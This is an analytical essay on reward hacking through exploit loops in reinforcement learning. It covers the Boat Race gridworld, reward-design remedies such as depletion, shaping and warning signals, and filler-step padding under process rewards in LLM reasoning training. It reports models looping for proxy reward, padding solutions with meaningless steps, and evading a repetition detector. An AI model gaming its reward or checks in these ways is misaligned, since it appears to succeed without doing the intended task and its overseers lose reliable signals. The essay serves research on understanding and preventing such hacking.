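Çağatan and Zhao's language models did the same in 50-step episodes. After training, the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models reached a proxy reward of about 22 and a hidden score of about 0. The highest possible proxy reward in 50 steps is 25, which requires 25 entries onto arrow tiles, so the models missed about one entry per episode. The 7-billion-parameter result comes from three runs. The researchers stopped training the 14-billion-parameter model before it fully converged.

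The order in which an agent learns may explain why loops are so common. If a Q-learning agent's value estimates all start at zero, stepping onto the first arrow tile a few times gives it a positive estimate for the corner where it started, because that corner leads to a reward. Its estimate for the next corner is still zero, so stepping back looks better than stepping forward. With more exploration, the estimate for the next corner would catch up with the estimate for the starting corner but, apart from estimation errors, would not overtake it.

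### Language models without training on the task

Çağatan and Zhao also tested larger language models that had not been trained on the gridworld. The table adds calculated scores for comparison. The last column gives the average number of rewarded entries onto arrow tiles, calculated from the proxy reward, since each entry adds 3 points and the 50 steps subtract 50 points in total.

| Agent | Proxy reward | Hidden score | Paid entries, out of 25 |
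|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect laps (calculated) | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Perfect back-and-forth loop (calculated) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Random moves (calculated) | −31 | −25 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −18.98 | −14.00 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.94 | −9.06 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, with an instruction to complete laps | 6.82 | 21.96 | 18.9 |
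| Qwen2.5-7B before training | −24.20 | −23.08 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | about 22 | about 0 | about 24 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a large open-weight model that reasons at length before acting, completed laps almost perfectly, apparently because it inferred from the arrows that it should follow the track. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, fell into a two-tile loop. In the episode that Çağatan and Zhao illustrate, the loop began after step 36 and continued even after the model's reasoning mentioned the back-and-forth movement.

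The researchers describe this as an exploit, but the prompts included only the grid, the model's position, the available moves and the last few steps, with no mention of any reward. GPT-5-mini could have guessed that arrow tiles were worth entering, but it might equally have been confused. The prompt in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) is a better test of deliberate reward-seeking because it includes both rewards and an instruction to maximise the total over 20 steps.

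GPT-5-mini doesn't seem to have exploited the reward efficiently either. A perfect loop from the first step would have earned 25 points with a hidden score of 0. The model averaged 9.43 points, so it wasted moves, and its hidden score of 12.66 means it usually made at least a lap and a half of net progress. With more reasoning effort, its hidden score rose by two thirds to 21.2, which suggests that the extra reasoning helped somewhat. Çağatan and Zhao, however, call the two results comparable and conclude that the loop doesn't come from too little reasoning.

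They also describe Qwen3-235B-Instruct's behaviour as a clear exploit, which is hard to reconcile with a proxy reward of −19.94. An exploit should earn a lot of proxy reward, and this model did only slightly better than random moves would. Telling it to complete laps raised its proxy reward by almost 27 points and its hidden score by 31. The instruction seems to have supplied guidance the model lacked, so the result doesn't show that stating the goal would stop a model that loops because looping earns reward.

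Training on the proxy reward also improved the hidden score. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored about as well as random moves, which run into a wall half the time. Each collision lowers the proxy reward by one point and, under the environment's code, the hidden score by one point too. Training removed most of these collisions, so the hidden score rose from −23 to about 0. The gap between the two scores widened because the proxy reward rose much further.

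### Was it a failure to explore?

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the trained models' loop to a failure to explore, since the models never sampled the better policy of completing laps. But that policy is better only by the hidden score, which was not used in training, so training would have given even a model that found it little incentive to switch.

They trained the model with GRPO. Suppose one of the four rollouts in a group completes laps, the other three go back and forth, and none wastes a move. All four earn 25 points, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the lap. If the other three each missed one tile, training would favour the lap, but it would favour a perfect back-and-forth rollout in its place just as much.

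Çağatan and Zhao add that GRPO scores an episode by its total reward, so a model that completes most of a lap gets much the same signal as one that loops from the start. Scoring each step separately would not help, because stepping forward from an arrow tile is worth exactly as much as stepping back.

An error in the maximum scores may have made the loop look like a missed opportunity. Çağatan and Zhao list approximate maximums of 50 for proxy reward and 45 for the hidden score, which they inferred from the original paper. The proxy maximum of 50 applies to the original 100-step episodes. Their episodes had 50 steps, so the maximums should be 25 for proxy reward and 50 for the hidden score. The trained models' 22 points were therefore 88 percent of the available proxy reward, but they look like less than half when measured against 50. Qwen3-235B-Thinking's results also point to the error,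 since its hidden score of 48.42 exceeds the listed maximum and its nearly perfect laps earned only 24.07 points of proxy reward.

The researchers also tried several remedies, but not all of them on the Boat Race.

| Change | Tried on the Boat Race? | Tried on other tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger trained models | Yes | Yes |
| Bonus for randomness in the model's output | Yes | Yes |
| Step-by-step credit for actions | No | Absent Supervisor and Island Navigation |
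| Prompt that encourages exploration | No | Absent Supervisor |
| Longer history of past moves | No | Absent Supervisor |
| Stating the goal | Yes, without training | No |
| More reasoning effort or longer output | Yes, without training | No |

The failure of step-by-step credit, exploration prompts and longer histories is therefore not direct evidence about the Boat Race. Larger models and the randomness bonus did fail there, as expected if laps earn no extra reward. Exploration may still have mattered, because the behaviour a model samples first can determine which of several equally rewarded policies it learns.

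A September 2026 experiment separates the effect of the reward from the difficulty of learning laps. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* describes ten small policy networks trained with PPO on the hidden score instead of the proxy. All ten learned to circle the track, so the network and algorithm could learn laps when laps earned more reward. The researchers chose the hidden score because an agent trained on the proxy alone discovers the exploit, although they give no figures for such agents. The comparison is imperfect because the hidden score rewards every clockwise move, which gives the agent more guidance than the proxy does.

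The researchers then adjusted the weights of the ten lap-following networks in small steps, making each network behave as differently as possible while keeping its proxy return roughly the same. Three of the ten ended up going back and forth on a single arrow tile. This supports the arithmetic, since these three changed from laps to loops with little change in proxy return. It doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce the same change, because the search looked for different behaviour.

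Slowing the refill slightly would directly test whether the agent loops because it fails to explore. In the standard game, an arrow tile gives its reward again after two steps. If it took three, laps would still earn 25 points in 50 steps, because the agent returns to each tile only every eight steps. Going back and forth would earn −11, since only every second entry would be rewarded. If Çağatan and Zhao's models still settled on going back and forth after training under this rule, failure to explore would be a good explanation. If they learned to complete laps, the original loop probably persisted because laps earned no more than going back and forth.

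## Changing the reward so that leaving pays

If a loop already earns the most reward available, better training will only make the agent loop more reliably, so the designer has to change the reward or the objective. Under the leaving rule, the agent should stay while its reward per step exceeds (1 − γ)W, where W is the value of leaving. The designer can lower the reward for staying, raise the value of leaving, or stop repeated rewards from adding up. Suppose throughout that the loop yields 1 point per step, the goal is 100 steps away and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent should leave only when the goal is worth more than 273 points.

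### Making the reward run down

A goal worth only 100 points has a discounted value of 36.6 from the loop, so the agent should leave once the loop yields less than 0.37 points per step. A loop with a steady reward never gets that low. If each collection halves the next reward, however, the agent should collect 1 point, then 0.5, and leave before the third collection, which would yield only 0.25. Slower depletion also works, but the agent should stay longer, for about 100 steps if the reward falls by 1 percent each time.

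Exactly when the agent leaves hardly matters here. Leaving after two collections is worth 37.4 points, leaving after three is worth 37.3, and leaving at once is worth 36.6, while staying forever is worth less than 2. Training therefore gives a strong signal against looping, provided the agent reaches the goal often enough to learn its value. Even an agent that can't see how depleted the targets are should leave, because leaving at once is far better than never leaving.

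Foraging theory supports this change more directly than any other because the change turns an endless loop into the kind of patch that Charnov's theorem describes. Trained agents have left such patches at nearly the right time. Whidden's fix for the Pokémon agent that watched water and flowers also worked this way.

Depletion fails if the reward comes back too fast, so the designer should add up the refill rates of all targets within easy reach. If each target is worth 1 point and takes 30 steps to return, three targets supply 0.1 points per step, which is too little to keep the agent there, but twelve supply 0.4, which is enough.

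Depletion can also remove reward that the designer wants to keep. If the targets in a boat race never return, they no longer guide a boat on its second lap. The designer can avoid this by making refill depend on progress instead of time. Targets that return only when the boat completes a lap would reward every lap but not repeated circling in a lagoon.

### Rewards that the agent can collect only once

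A reward that can be collected only once is the extreme case of a depleting patch. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained agents on the first several hours of the game and gave them 0.005 points for each map coordinate they visited for the first time in an episode. Pacing between two visited tiles therefore earns nothing. Agents trained without this reward visited an average of 35 coordinates and completed none of the story milestones, while the standard agents visited about 4,300 coordinates.

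The agent needs a memory to make good use of one-time rewards. A tile gives a reward on the first visit and nothing on the second, so an agent that can't tell which tiles it has visited can't learn to head for new ones. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) provides a general solution by adding a running summary of past rewards to the state, so that an ordinary learning algorithm can maximise the total. Three targets need only three yes-or-no entries, but a large map needs many more. Pleines and colleagues gave their agents a 48-by-48 picture of the visited coordinates around the player.

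Mudireddy and Patibandla trained agents for 300,000 steps with and without a picture like this to test how much it helps. Agents with the picture visited 48.1 different positions per episode, compared with 34.2 without it, and the number of steps per position fell from 4.8 to 3.1. They also report that coverage of the starting town more than tripled, from 12 to 41 percent. Positions per episode rose by only 41 percent, so the two figures probably don't measure the same thing. Both suggest that agents used the picture to avoid places they had already visited.

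### Charging for time

Many designers subtract a small cost at every step to encourage the agent to finish. If each step costs c points, looping forever is worth (r − c)/(1 − γ), where r is the loop's reward per step before the cost. Going to a terminal goal D steps away is worth γ^D × G minus the cost of the trip, which is c(1 − γ^D)/(1 − γ). The agent should leave when

G > r/(γ^D(1 − γ)) − c/(1 − γ)

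The first term is the threshold without a step penalty. A penalty of 1 point per step lowers the threshold from 273 to 173. The loop then yields no net reward, but the goal's reward still has to offset the penalties for the steps taken to reach it.

A step penalty works because finishing the episode stops it, but failing can stop it too, as it did for the language models that learned to drown in Island Navigation. If a hazard five steps from the loop ends the episode with no other penalty, reaching the goal must give the agent a higher return than either going to the hazard or staying in the loop.

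| Cost per step | Goal reward needed to beat the loop | Goal reward needed to beat the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 273 | 0 |
| 1 | 173 | 160 |
| 2 | 73 | 320 |

With a step penalty of 2, the goal reward has to be larger than with no step penalty. The best step penalty in this example is about 1.05, which lowers the required goal reward to 168. Penalizing the hazard would allow a larger step penalty, but the designer would have to anticipate every way of ending the episode early.

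If the episode never ends, a step penalty does not change which policy is best, because it lowers every policy's return by the same amount. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, make this point about adding any constant to the reward. It also holds for episodes of fixed length. In Leike and colleagues' Boat Race, for example, a boat loses the same total reward whether it completes laps or goes back and forth. The penalty would matter if the race ended after a certain number of laps.

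### Larger, nearer and repeatable goals

If the reward for a terminal goal is 200 points, raising it to 300 is enough to make leaving worthwhile. This is the simplest change when the reward is only slightly too small, but it becomes impractical when the goal is very distant. In Pokémon Red, the agents took more than 3,000 steps on average to defeat the first gym leader, Brock, and trained with γ = 0.997. At that distance, the 2-point reward for an important battle is worth about 0.0002 points when discounted to the start. The reward would have to be more than 8,000 points to be worth 1 point at the start.

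A larger reward for one thing also makes everything else less attractive. When Pleines and colleagues multiplied the reward for new coordinates by ten, the agents avoided battles and menus to save steps for exploring. Only 4 percent defeated Brock, compared with 99 percent before. The background rate helps to explain this. Ignoring discounting and other rewards, an agent that can earn 0.005 points per step by exploring should accept a 2-point battle if it takes no more than 400 steps. At 0.05 points per step, the limit is 40 steps. The agents also visited only about 3,300 coordinates, fewer than before, probably because episodes were extended only when an agent completed events such as battles.

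Rewards along the way can help where a larger final reward can't. With a 200-point terminal goal, heading for the goal is worth 73 points, compared with 100 for looping. A one-time reward of 50 points halfway raises the value of the trip by 30 points to 103, so the agent should leave the loop. At the halfway point, going on is worth 121 points and returning to the loop is worth 61, so the agent should continue.

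In this example, the agent should go on to the goal only if the subgoal is at least 16 steps from the loop. If the same 50 points lie only 10 steps away, the agent should collect them and go back, because from there the goal is worth 81 points and the loop 90. The designer therefore has to check the leaving rule at every subgoal as well as at the start. The subgoals must also give their reward only once, or the agent may stay at one of them.

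Making the goal repeatable lowers the threshold from 273 to 173 without increasing the goal's reward. Knox and Stone tested this change with people who trained agents by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. The agents had to navigate a 30-state gridworld, and the trainers often created rewarding loops by accident. When the episode ended at the goal, agents did much worse as γ rose. The researchers then sent each agent back to the start when it reached the goal and counted the reward it earned afterwards as part of the same return.

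With this change, 19 of the 23 agents at γ = 0.99 reached the goal five times within 300 steps, and 18 of those also reached it from all ten test positions off their usual route. But the learning algorithm could update its value estimate for every state about 40 times per step, which is impossible in a large environment. When Knox and Stone used an algorithm that mostly updated nearby states, generally positive feedback caused problems even with a repeatable goal.

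This change suits tasks that make sense to repeat, such as laps. For a task that should happen once, the repetition can exist only in training, and the designer has to make sure the deployed agent stops when it has finished.

### Rewarding progress without rewarding circles

Rewards for progress can create loops of their own. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated bicycle to balance and ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

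Klassen (2016) gives a numerical example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Every step subtracts 1 point, and a step towards the goal also adds 3. One step forward and one step back then yield 2 − 1 = 1 point, and the agent can repeat this forever. If a step back also subtracts 3 points, the pair yields 2 − 4 = −2, which is the ordinary penalty for two steps.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this correction. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher nearer the goal. For a move from s to s′, the agent then receives the extra reward

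γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. To see what it adds to a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discount each extra reward and add them up:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. After T steps, the sum is

γ^T × Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

On a closed loop, the agent ends where it started, so s_T = s₀. Without discounting, the shaping rewards sum to zero. With discounting, one circuit sums to −(1 − γ^T)Φ(s₀). Repeating the circuit forever multiplies this by 1/(1 − γ^T), so the total is −Φ(s₀). *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves that every infinite path from the same starting state has this total if the potential is bounded. Shaping of this kind therefore can't make circling more attractive than any other behaviour.

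For the same reason, potential-based shaping can't remove the incentive to loop when looping already earns more than the goal under the original reward. With a 200-point goal, looping is worth 100 points and going to the goal is worth 73. Suppose the designer gives the agent's current state a potential of 73 and the end of the episode a potential of zero. Both values fall by 73, to 27 and 0, so looping is still better by 27 points. The difference is the same for any potential that is zero at the end of the episode. A positive potential there would in effect increase the reward for reaching the goal.

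Shaping is more useful against a discovery failure. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one whose initial value estimates already include the potential. In an unrewarded corridor, a potential that rises towards the goal encourages a Q-learning agent to go further before it has ever reached the end. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the true value of each state, which the designer usually has to estimate from something like distance.

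The discount factor in the formula is easy to forget. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that rewards for plain step-to-step improvement don't cancel exactly when the agent discounts future rewards. Suppose an agent gains 1 point for each step forward and loses 1 for each step back. Without discounting, walking 100 steps forward and 100 back adds up to zero. At γ = 0.99, the losses count for less because they come later, and repeating the trip forever is worth 46 points.

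Leike and colleagues suggest that one way to understand the Boat Race loop is that its reward is not potential-shaped. But if the designer replaced the arrow rewards with a potential based on the boat's position, laps would earn no more than going back and forth, because both return the boat to where it started. To reward laps, the designer has to count them, or reward clockwise movement and penalize counterclockwise movement, as the hidden score does.

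### A healing reward with the same fault

Pleines and colleagues gave their Pokémon agents a reward for regaining health but no penalty for losing it, so an agent could earn the reward repeatedly by getting hurt and recovering. The agents that started with the Pokémon Bulbasaur did this in a cave on the way to Cerulean City. Bulbasaur has an attack that drains health from its opponent, and the wild Zubats in the cave can drain it back, so the battles were almost endless. These agents healed about 399 times per episode, compared with 23 for skilled human players, and none reached the city.

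The researchers then removed the healing reward. The table shows the share of episodes in which agents reached Cerulean City.

| Starting Pokémon | With healing reward | Without healing reward |
|---|---|---|
| Squirtle | 85% | 91% |
| Squirtle, with faster text and no battle animations | 93% | 73% |
| Charmander | 53% | 88% |
| Bulbasaur | 0% | 26% |
| Agent chooses | 75% | 45% |

Pleines and colleagues write that removing the reward generally lowered performance, except with Bulbasaur. Agents without the reward stopped visiting healing centres, so after a defeat they restarted from much further back. But Charmander agents also did better without the reward, and Squirtle agents reached the city slightly more often, though fewer went on to win the second gym battle. Each figure comes from five training runs with widely varying results, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

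A potential based on health would be a natural alternative to removing the reward. The agent would lose reward when hurt and regain it when healed, so a cycle of injury and recovery would give it no net reward. However, any lasting incentive to visit healing centres would then have to come from the other rewards. The researchers did not test this.

### Penalising the loop itself

Mudireddy and Patibandla detected loops and penalised them. Their Pokémon agent lost a little reward after more than three visits to the same tile and more after five. It also lost reward for repeating patterns of button presses and returning to the same small area. In samples of 1,000 episodes, the share of loop episodes fell from 41.2 to 4.7 percent.

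The result is limited because the measure counts much the same behaviour that the penalties target. An episode counted as a loop if the agent visited one tile more than ten times or triggered the pattern detector more than twenty times. Walking ten times round a circuit of 30 tiles would not count as a loop. The comparison shows that the agents responded to the penalties, but there are no figures for how often they completed their tasks without the penalties.

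The reward that encouraged the loops may still have been in place. The published reward list includes 0.2 points for each tile moved, whether or not the tile is new. At the γ of 0.999 used in training, pacing forever would be worth about 200 points if it incurred no penalties. Entering the tall grass gives 20 points and ends the episode. New tiles give much more reward than pacing, but an agent with none left would do better to pace than to finish, unless little time remained. Removing the reward for distance would address the cause, and the rewards for new tiles would still encourage movement.

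Penalties also have side effects. Large ones made training collapse, so Mudireddy and Patibandla cut them to about a tenth of their original size, between 0.02 and 0.2 points. One penalty of that size may not cancel the reward for moving, although several can apply at once. Penalties for revisiting tiles discourage an agent from walking back out of a dead end. The system also gives a small bonus for breaking out of a repetitive pattern. If that bonus were larger than the penalty for starting the pattern, the agent could earn reward by repeatedly starting and stopping.

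### Objectives that limit repeated reward

A designer can also limit the total reward from repeated targets. Suppose the loop's targets can contribute at most 50 points in total and a terminal goal is worth 200. The agent should loop for 50 steps and then leave, because staying is then worth nothing and leaving is worth 73 points. Unlike the depletion of a single patch, this limit also applies to every other loop of the same kind. As with one-time rewards, the agent must be able to observe how much it has already collected.

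A limit can reduce the reward instead of ending it. Pleines and colleagues gave 0.5 points for each level that the agent's team gained until the team's levels totaled 22, and a quarter as much after that, to discourage agents from fighting weak wild Pokémon indefinitely. A reduced reward can still keep an agent in the patch if it stays above the leaving threshold. In this case, the agents did slightly better with no level reward, completing 4.6 of the seven milestones on average instead of 4.2. Their strongest Pokémon reached about level 27 either way, so the reward seems to have been unnecessary.

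Maximum-reward objectives go further and count only the best single reward. Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning*, proposed one for problems such as drug discovery, where only the best molecule matters. In the discounted version, the return is

max(r₁, γr₂, γ²r₃, …)

Hitting the same 1-point target a thousand times is then worth no more than hitting it once. The agent should leave when γ^D × G exceeds 1, so the goal needs to be worth only 2.73 points instead of 273. A low discount factor is still a problem because at γ = 0.9, the goal would have to be worth more than 37,000 points.

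Random rewards make this objective harder to learn. Suppose an agent has received 6 points and can choose between two options. The first gives 12 or 0 with equal probability, and the second gives 9 or 7 with equal probability. The first option has an expected maximum of 9, because the agent keeps its 6 if it draws 0. The second has an expected maximum of 8. An agent using the earlier learning rule averages the future rewards before comparing them with the 6, so it values the first option at 6 and wrongly chooses the second.

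In *To the Max*, Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024) correct this by telling the agent the best reward it has received so far, adjusted for discounting. Their corrected method did better than standard algorithms in a simulated maze. They also compared a simpler maximum-reward method with ordinary learning on a chain of five states, where one state gave a small reward and the last gave a larger one. When training rarely included moves into the last state, the maximum-reward learner found the best policy much faster. Going to the last state was best under both objectives, so the chain experiment doesn't test whether an agent will abandon a loop that yields more reward under the ordinary objective.

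The objective can also leave an agent with no reason to leave the loop. A goal worth 3 points has a discounted value of 1.10 when the agent first reaches the loop, so the agent should leave at once. If it collects a 1-point target and then delays for ten steps, the goal's discounted value falls below the point it already has, and leaving and staying become equally good. The objective is also a poor fit for tasks where the total matters, such as completing many laps, or where the agent must avoid damage, since bad rewards don't count once the agent has received a good one.

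### Human feedback and danger signals

OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the CoastRunners boat from circling. That could work if the agent learned to expect criticism on every circuit. For the agent to leave for a goal worth 100 points, feedback would have to reduce the loop's reward from 1 point per step to below 0.37 for as long as the loop continued. A few human judgements could do this only if a learned reward model applied them to all similar behaviour. OpenAI also proposed learning from human demonstrations, since most people would try to finish the race.

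However, human feedback can also create loops, because people tend to praise more than they criticise. A trainer who praises every step in the right direction can easily make the same mistake as the designers of the bicycle's reward. Knox and Stone found that 45 of 46 trainers in earlier experiments had given more positive than negative reward in total. They built reward models from the feedback of 19 of these trainers, who had taught an agent to drive a car up a hill, and trained a new agent on each model. At γ = 1, all 19 agents ended with the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. In the later gridworld experiment, 35 of 42 reward models contained at least one loop with a positive total reward.

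Purely negative feedback would remove these loops. Knox and Stone rejected it because, like a high step cost, it makes any way of ending the episode attractive, including failure. They also found that most trainers adapted to agents that valued the future highly by giving more punishment than reward, perhaps because praise was not working.

Warnings require less from a supervisor than numerical rewards do. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, a language model planned its moves in gridworlds and received a one-bit warning for each dangerous step. After every three episodes, it used the warnings to rewrite its instructions. Its weights did not change, and it never saw the score the experimenter used to derive the warnings.

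The clearest evidence that warnings can outweigh reward comes from a gridworld with a box. The shortest route to the goal pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, and earns 45 points. A safer route earns 43. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually took the safer route after receiving warnings, but kept taking the shortest one when it reflected on reward alone. Taking the safer route meant losing only 2 points, and the task had no loop.

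The Boat Race result is less informative. The model completed laps from the start, so warnings had little to correct. When it reflected on reward alone, its median hidden score ended at −10, compared with 20 for laps. The paper describes this as reward hacking, but the visible reward also fell, from 10 points to −5, so the result doesn't show that warnings can end a reward-optimal loop.

In principle, warnings should still help in the Boat Race. Going back and forth would trigger a warning on every second step, and laps would trigger none. Because the two behaviours earn the same visible reward, even a tiny penalty for each warning would make laps better. In CoastRunners, where circling earned more than finishing, the penalty would have to exceed the difference, or the agent would have to treat warnings as a strict limit.

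Real warnings will also contain errors. When half of all safe steps triggered false warnings, the average hidden score across five gridworlds fell by only 15 percent. But in the Boat Race, a false-warning rate of just 5 percent reduced the score from 20 to −10, while higher rates did not. This may be chance, since each setting had only three runs. The study did not test missed warnings. These could be more serious for a loop, because an agent that never receives a warning has no reason to stop.

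The table matches each change to the problem it suits best.

| Change | Best suited to | Main risk or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Deplete the loop's reward or give it once | A reward-optimal loop with rewards that return | The agent may rotate among several patches, and one-time rewards need a memory |
| Charge for each step | A reward-optimal loop when the intended goal ends the episode | Failure may become attractive; no effect if the episode length is fixed |
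| Enlarge the goal | A reward-optimal loop where the goal falls slightly short | The agent may neglect other useful behaviour |
| Add one-time subgoals | A goal too distant for the discount factor, or a discovery failure | The agent may collect a subgoal and return to the loop |
| Make the goal repeatable | A reward-optimal loop when a patient agent loses future reward by finishing | The task may not make sense to repeat |
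| Use potential-based shaping | A discovery failure, or a loop created by rewards for progress | It can't remove a loop that the original reward pays for |
| Penalise detected loops | A known loop whose reward the designer can't remove | The agent may find a loop that the detector misses |
| Limit the total from repeated rewards | Reward-optimal loops in many places | The agent may loop until it reaches the limit |
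| Count only the maximum reward | A reward-optimal loop in a task where only the best result matters | It ignores totals and damage |
| Use warnings or human feedback | A tie between behaviours, or a goal that is hard to express as a reward | Praise can create new loops, and supervisors can miss old ones |

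## Repeated steps in language-model training

A language model can fall into an exploit loop without moving through an environment. If training rewards each acceptable step of a written solution, the model can earn more reward by writing steps that bring it no closer to an answer. Several of the remedies researchers have tried since 2024 resemble changes that end loops in games, but some have made models stop too soon.

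### Why an extra step earns reward

When developers train a model on mathematics problems, the simplest reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. This gives little guidance, because a solution with one slip in its last line gets the same reward as nonsense. Some developers therefore add a process reward model, a second neural network that reads the problem and the solution so far and scores how likely the latest step is to be correct, often between 0 and 1. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write the objective for such step rewards as a sum over all the steps.

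A solution of five steps that score 0.8 each has a total process reward of 4. If the model adds twenty filler steps, such as restating the question, that also score 0.8 each, the total rises to 20. The filler is a patch that doesn't deplete, because the twentieth filler step adds as much reward as the first.

Filler steps can score well because of how researchers train the scorer. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a language model write eight completions from each partial solution, and labelled the latest step correct if any completion reached the right answer. A harmless filler step should usually pass this test, because a solution that was on track before the step is still on track after it.

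Gao and colleagues also demonstrated the loop early on. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, giving it 5 points for a correct answer and up to 1 point for each step, so seven filler steps at 0.8 points each would earn more than a correct answer. The model learned to write many short steps, some only a word or an emoji. In one example, five ordinary steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98, while later steps such as "ready" and "nothing" scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Every positive score still added to the total, which reached 146.42. No step can score more than 1, so the model must have written well over a hundred steps.

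Before training, the model solved 24.9 percent of the problems in MATH, a test of competition mathematics. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 30.6 percent. With the step scores added, accuracy was 11.2 percent after one pass through the training problems, and it fell further after that.

The sum explains the padding but only part of the loss of accuracy. A model that maximised this reward would pad its solution until it had almost run out of space, then answer correctly and collect both rewards. In principle it could time this, because it can see everything it has written, unlike a boat without a clock. Perhaps the differences in the number of steps were so large that the 5 points for a correct answer had little influence on training.

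### Limiting the total

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each step's score r and replaces any positive result with zero:

min(r − η, 0)

A good step then earns nothing and a bad one loses points. The second, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last gets none because the reward for a correct answer already covers it. For a solution with K steps, the total is

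(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + r_(K−1) = r₁

Everything except the first step's score cancels, much as in potential-based shaping. The table applies the rules to the five-step solution, with the filler inserted after the first step.

| Rule | Five steps at 0.8 | With 20 filler steps at 0.8 | With 20 filler steps at 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.0 | 20.0 | 6.6 |
| Clip with a threshold of 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −13.4 |
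| Delta | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Delta limits the total, but it may not remove every incentive to pad. Learning algorithms usually credit a step with the reward from that step on, which under Delta is the step's own score plus any reward for a correct answer. Because the last step has no score, writing one more acceptable step can still earn slightly more credit than finishing. Applying Clip first removes this advantage because an acceptable step then scores zero too.

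The model reached 30.3 percent accuracy when trained with Clip, 30.7 percent with Delta and 31.4 percent with both. Clip and Delta prevented the collapse, but the process rewards then improved accuracy by less than one percentage point over rewarding correct answers alone. The combination also helped most of the other models that Gao and colleagues trained, which had up to 7 billion parameters.

Subtracting a constant penalty for each step is a less reliable remedy. In tests on artificially padded solutions, Gao and colleagues found that it could still favour the padding. If a filler step scores 0.8, a penalty below 0.8 leaves it with a positive net reward, while a higher penalty also gives a necessary step with the same score a negative one.

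*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) shows that a fixed penalty per step can shorten answers but lower accuracy. Without a penalty, a small model trained on both step rewards and final answers averaged 45.7 percent accuracy over six benchmarks and wrote 6,613 tokens (words and word fragments) per answer. A fixed penalty cut the length to 2,930 tokens and accuracy to 42.7 percent. An adaptive penalty cut the length less, to 4,367 tokens, but raised accuracy to 46.5 percent.

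### Counting only the worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) identify summing step scores as the main cause of this kind of reward hacking. Their method, PURE, values a solution by its lowest step score. Steps up to and including the worst one receive that score as their return, and later steps receive nothing. The padded solution in the example is then worth 0.8, the same as the original, or 0.13 if the filler scores badly.

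Both rules were tested on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that averaged 39.5 percent on five benchmarks before training. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and the average had dropped to about 30 percent by step 80. With the minimum, the best saved version reached 49.3 percent, slightly more than the 48.3 percent from training only on checked answers. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3 percent.

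When the reward was the sum of the step scores, the model learned to write general remarks about how to approach the problem and skip the solution. The scorer gave negative scores to wrong steps, so attempting a solution could lose points, while general remarks were safe. Agents in the game Pitfall stayed near the start for a similar reason.

Scoring an answer by its lowest step score led to the opposite failure, answers that were too short. After about 270 training steps without checked answers, the model began to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the scorer, which processes text from left to right and so scores each step without information about whether another follows. The minimum also favours short answers because an added step can lower it but never raise it. If step scores are spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, the expected minimum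 is 0.8 for one step, 0.67 for five and 0.62 for twenty-five.

These answers resemble leaving a patch too early, except that a forager that leaves early can feed elsewhere, while the model stops. Another short-answer failure came from how training calculated the average it compares each solution against. One method penalised solutions with many steps, so the model put everything into a single enormous step. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by calculating the average per token.

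Checking answers prevented the empty responses but not all repetition. When the researchers doubled the weight of the process rewards for another model, the answer checker accepted long, repetitive solutions that ended with the correct answer, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving no reward to solutions that a repetition detector flagged helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

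### Rewarding the part before the first mistake

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, use a second language model as a teacher to find the first mistake in each wrong solution. Training treats the part before the mistake more favourably than the part after it. If A is the advantage of a correct solution, each token before the mistake gets an advantage of

λA − b

Here λ sets the reward for correct reasoning in a solution that later fails, and b is an offset that makes the average advantage zero. If the result is positive, a model could gain by padding the early part of a solution it can't finish. With A = 1 and b = 0.05, a thousand tokens of padding add 950 to the total advantage at λ = 1 but subtract 50 at λ = 0.

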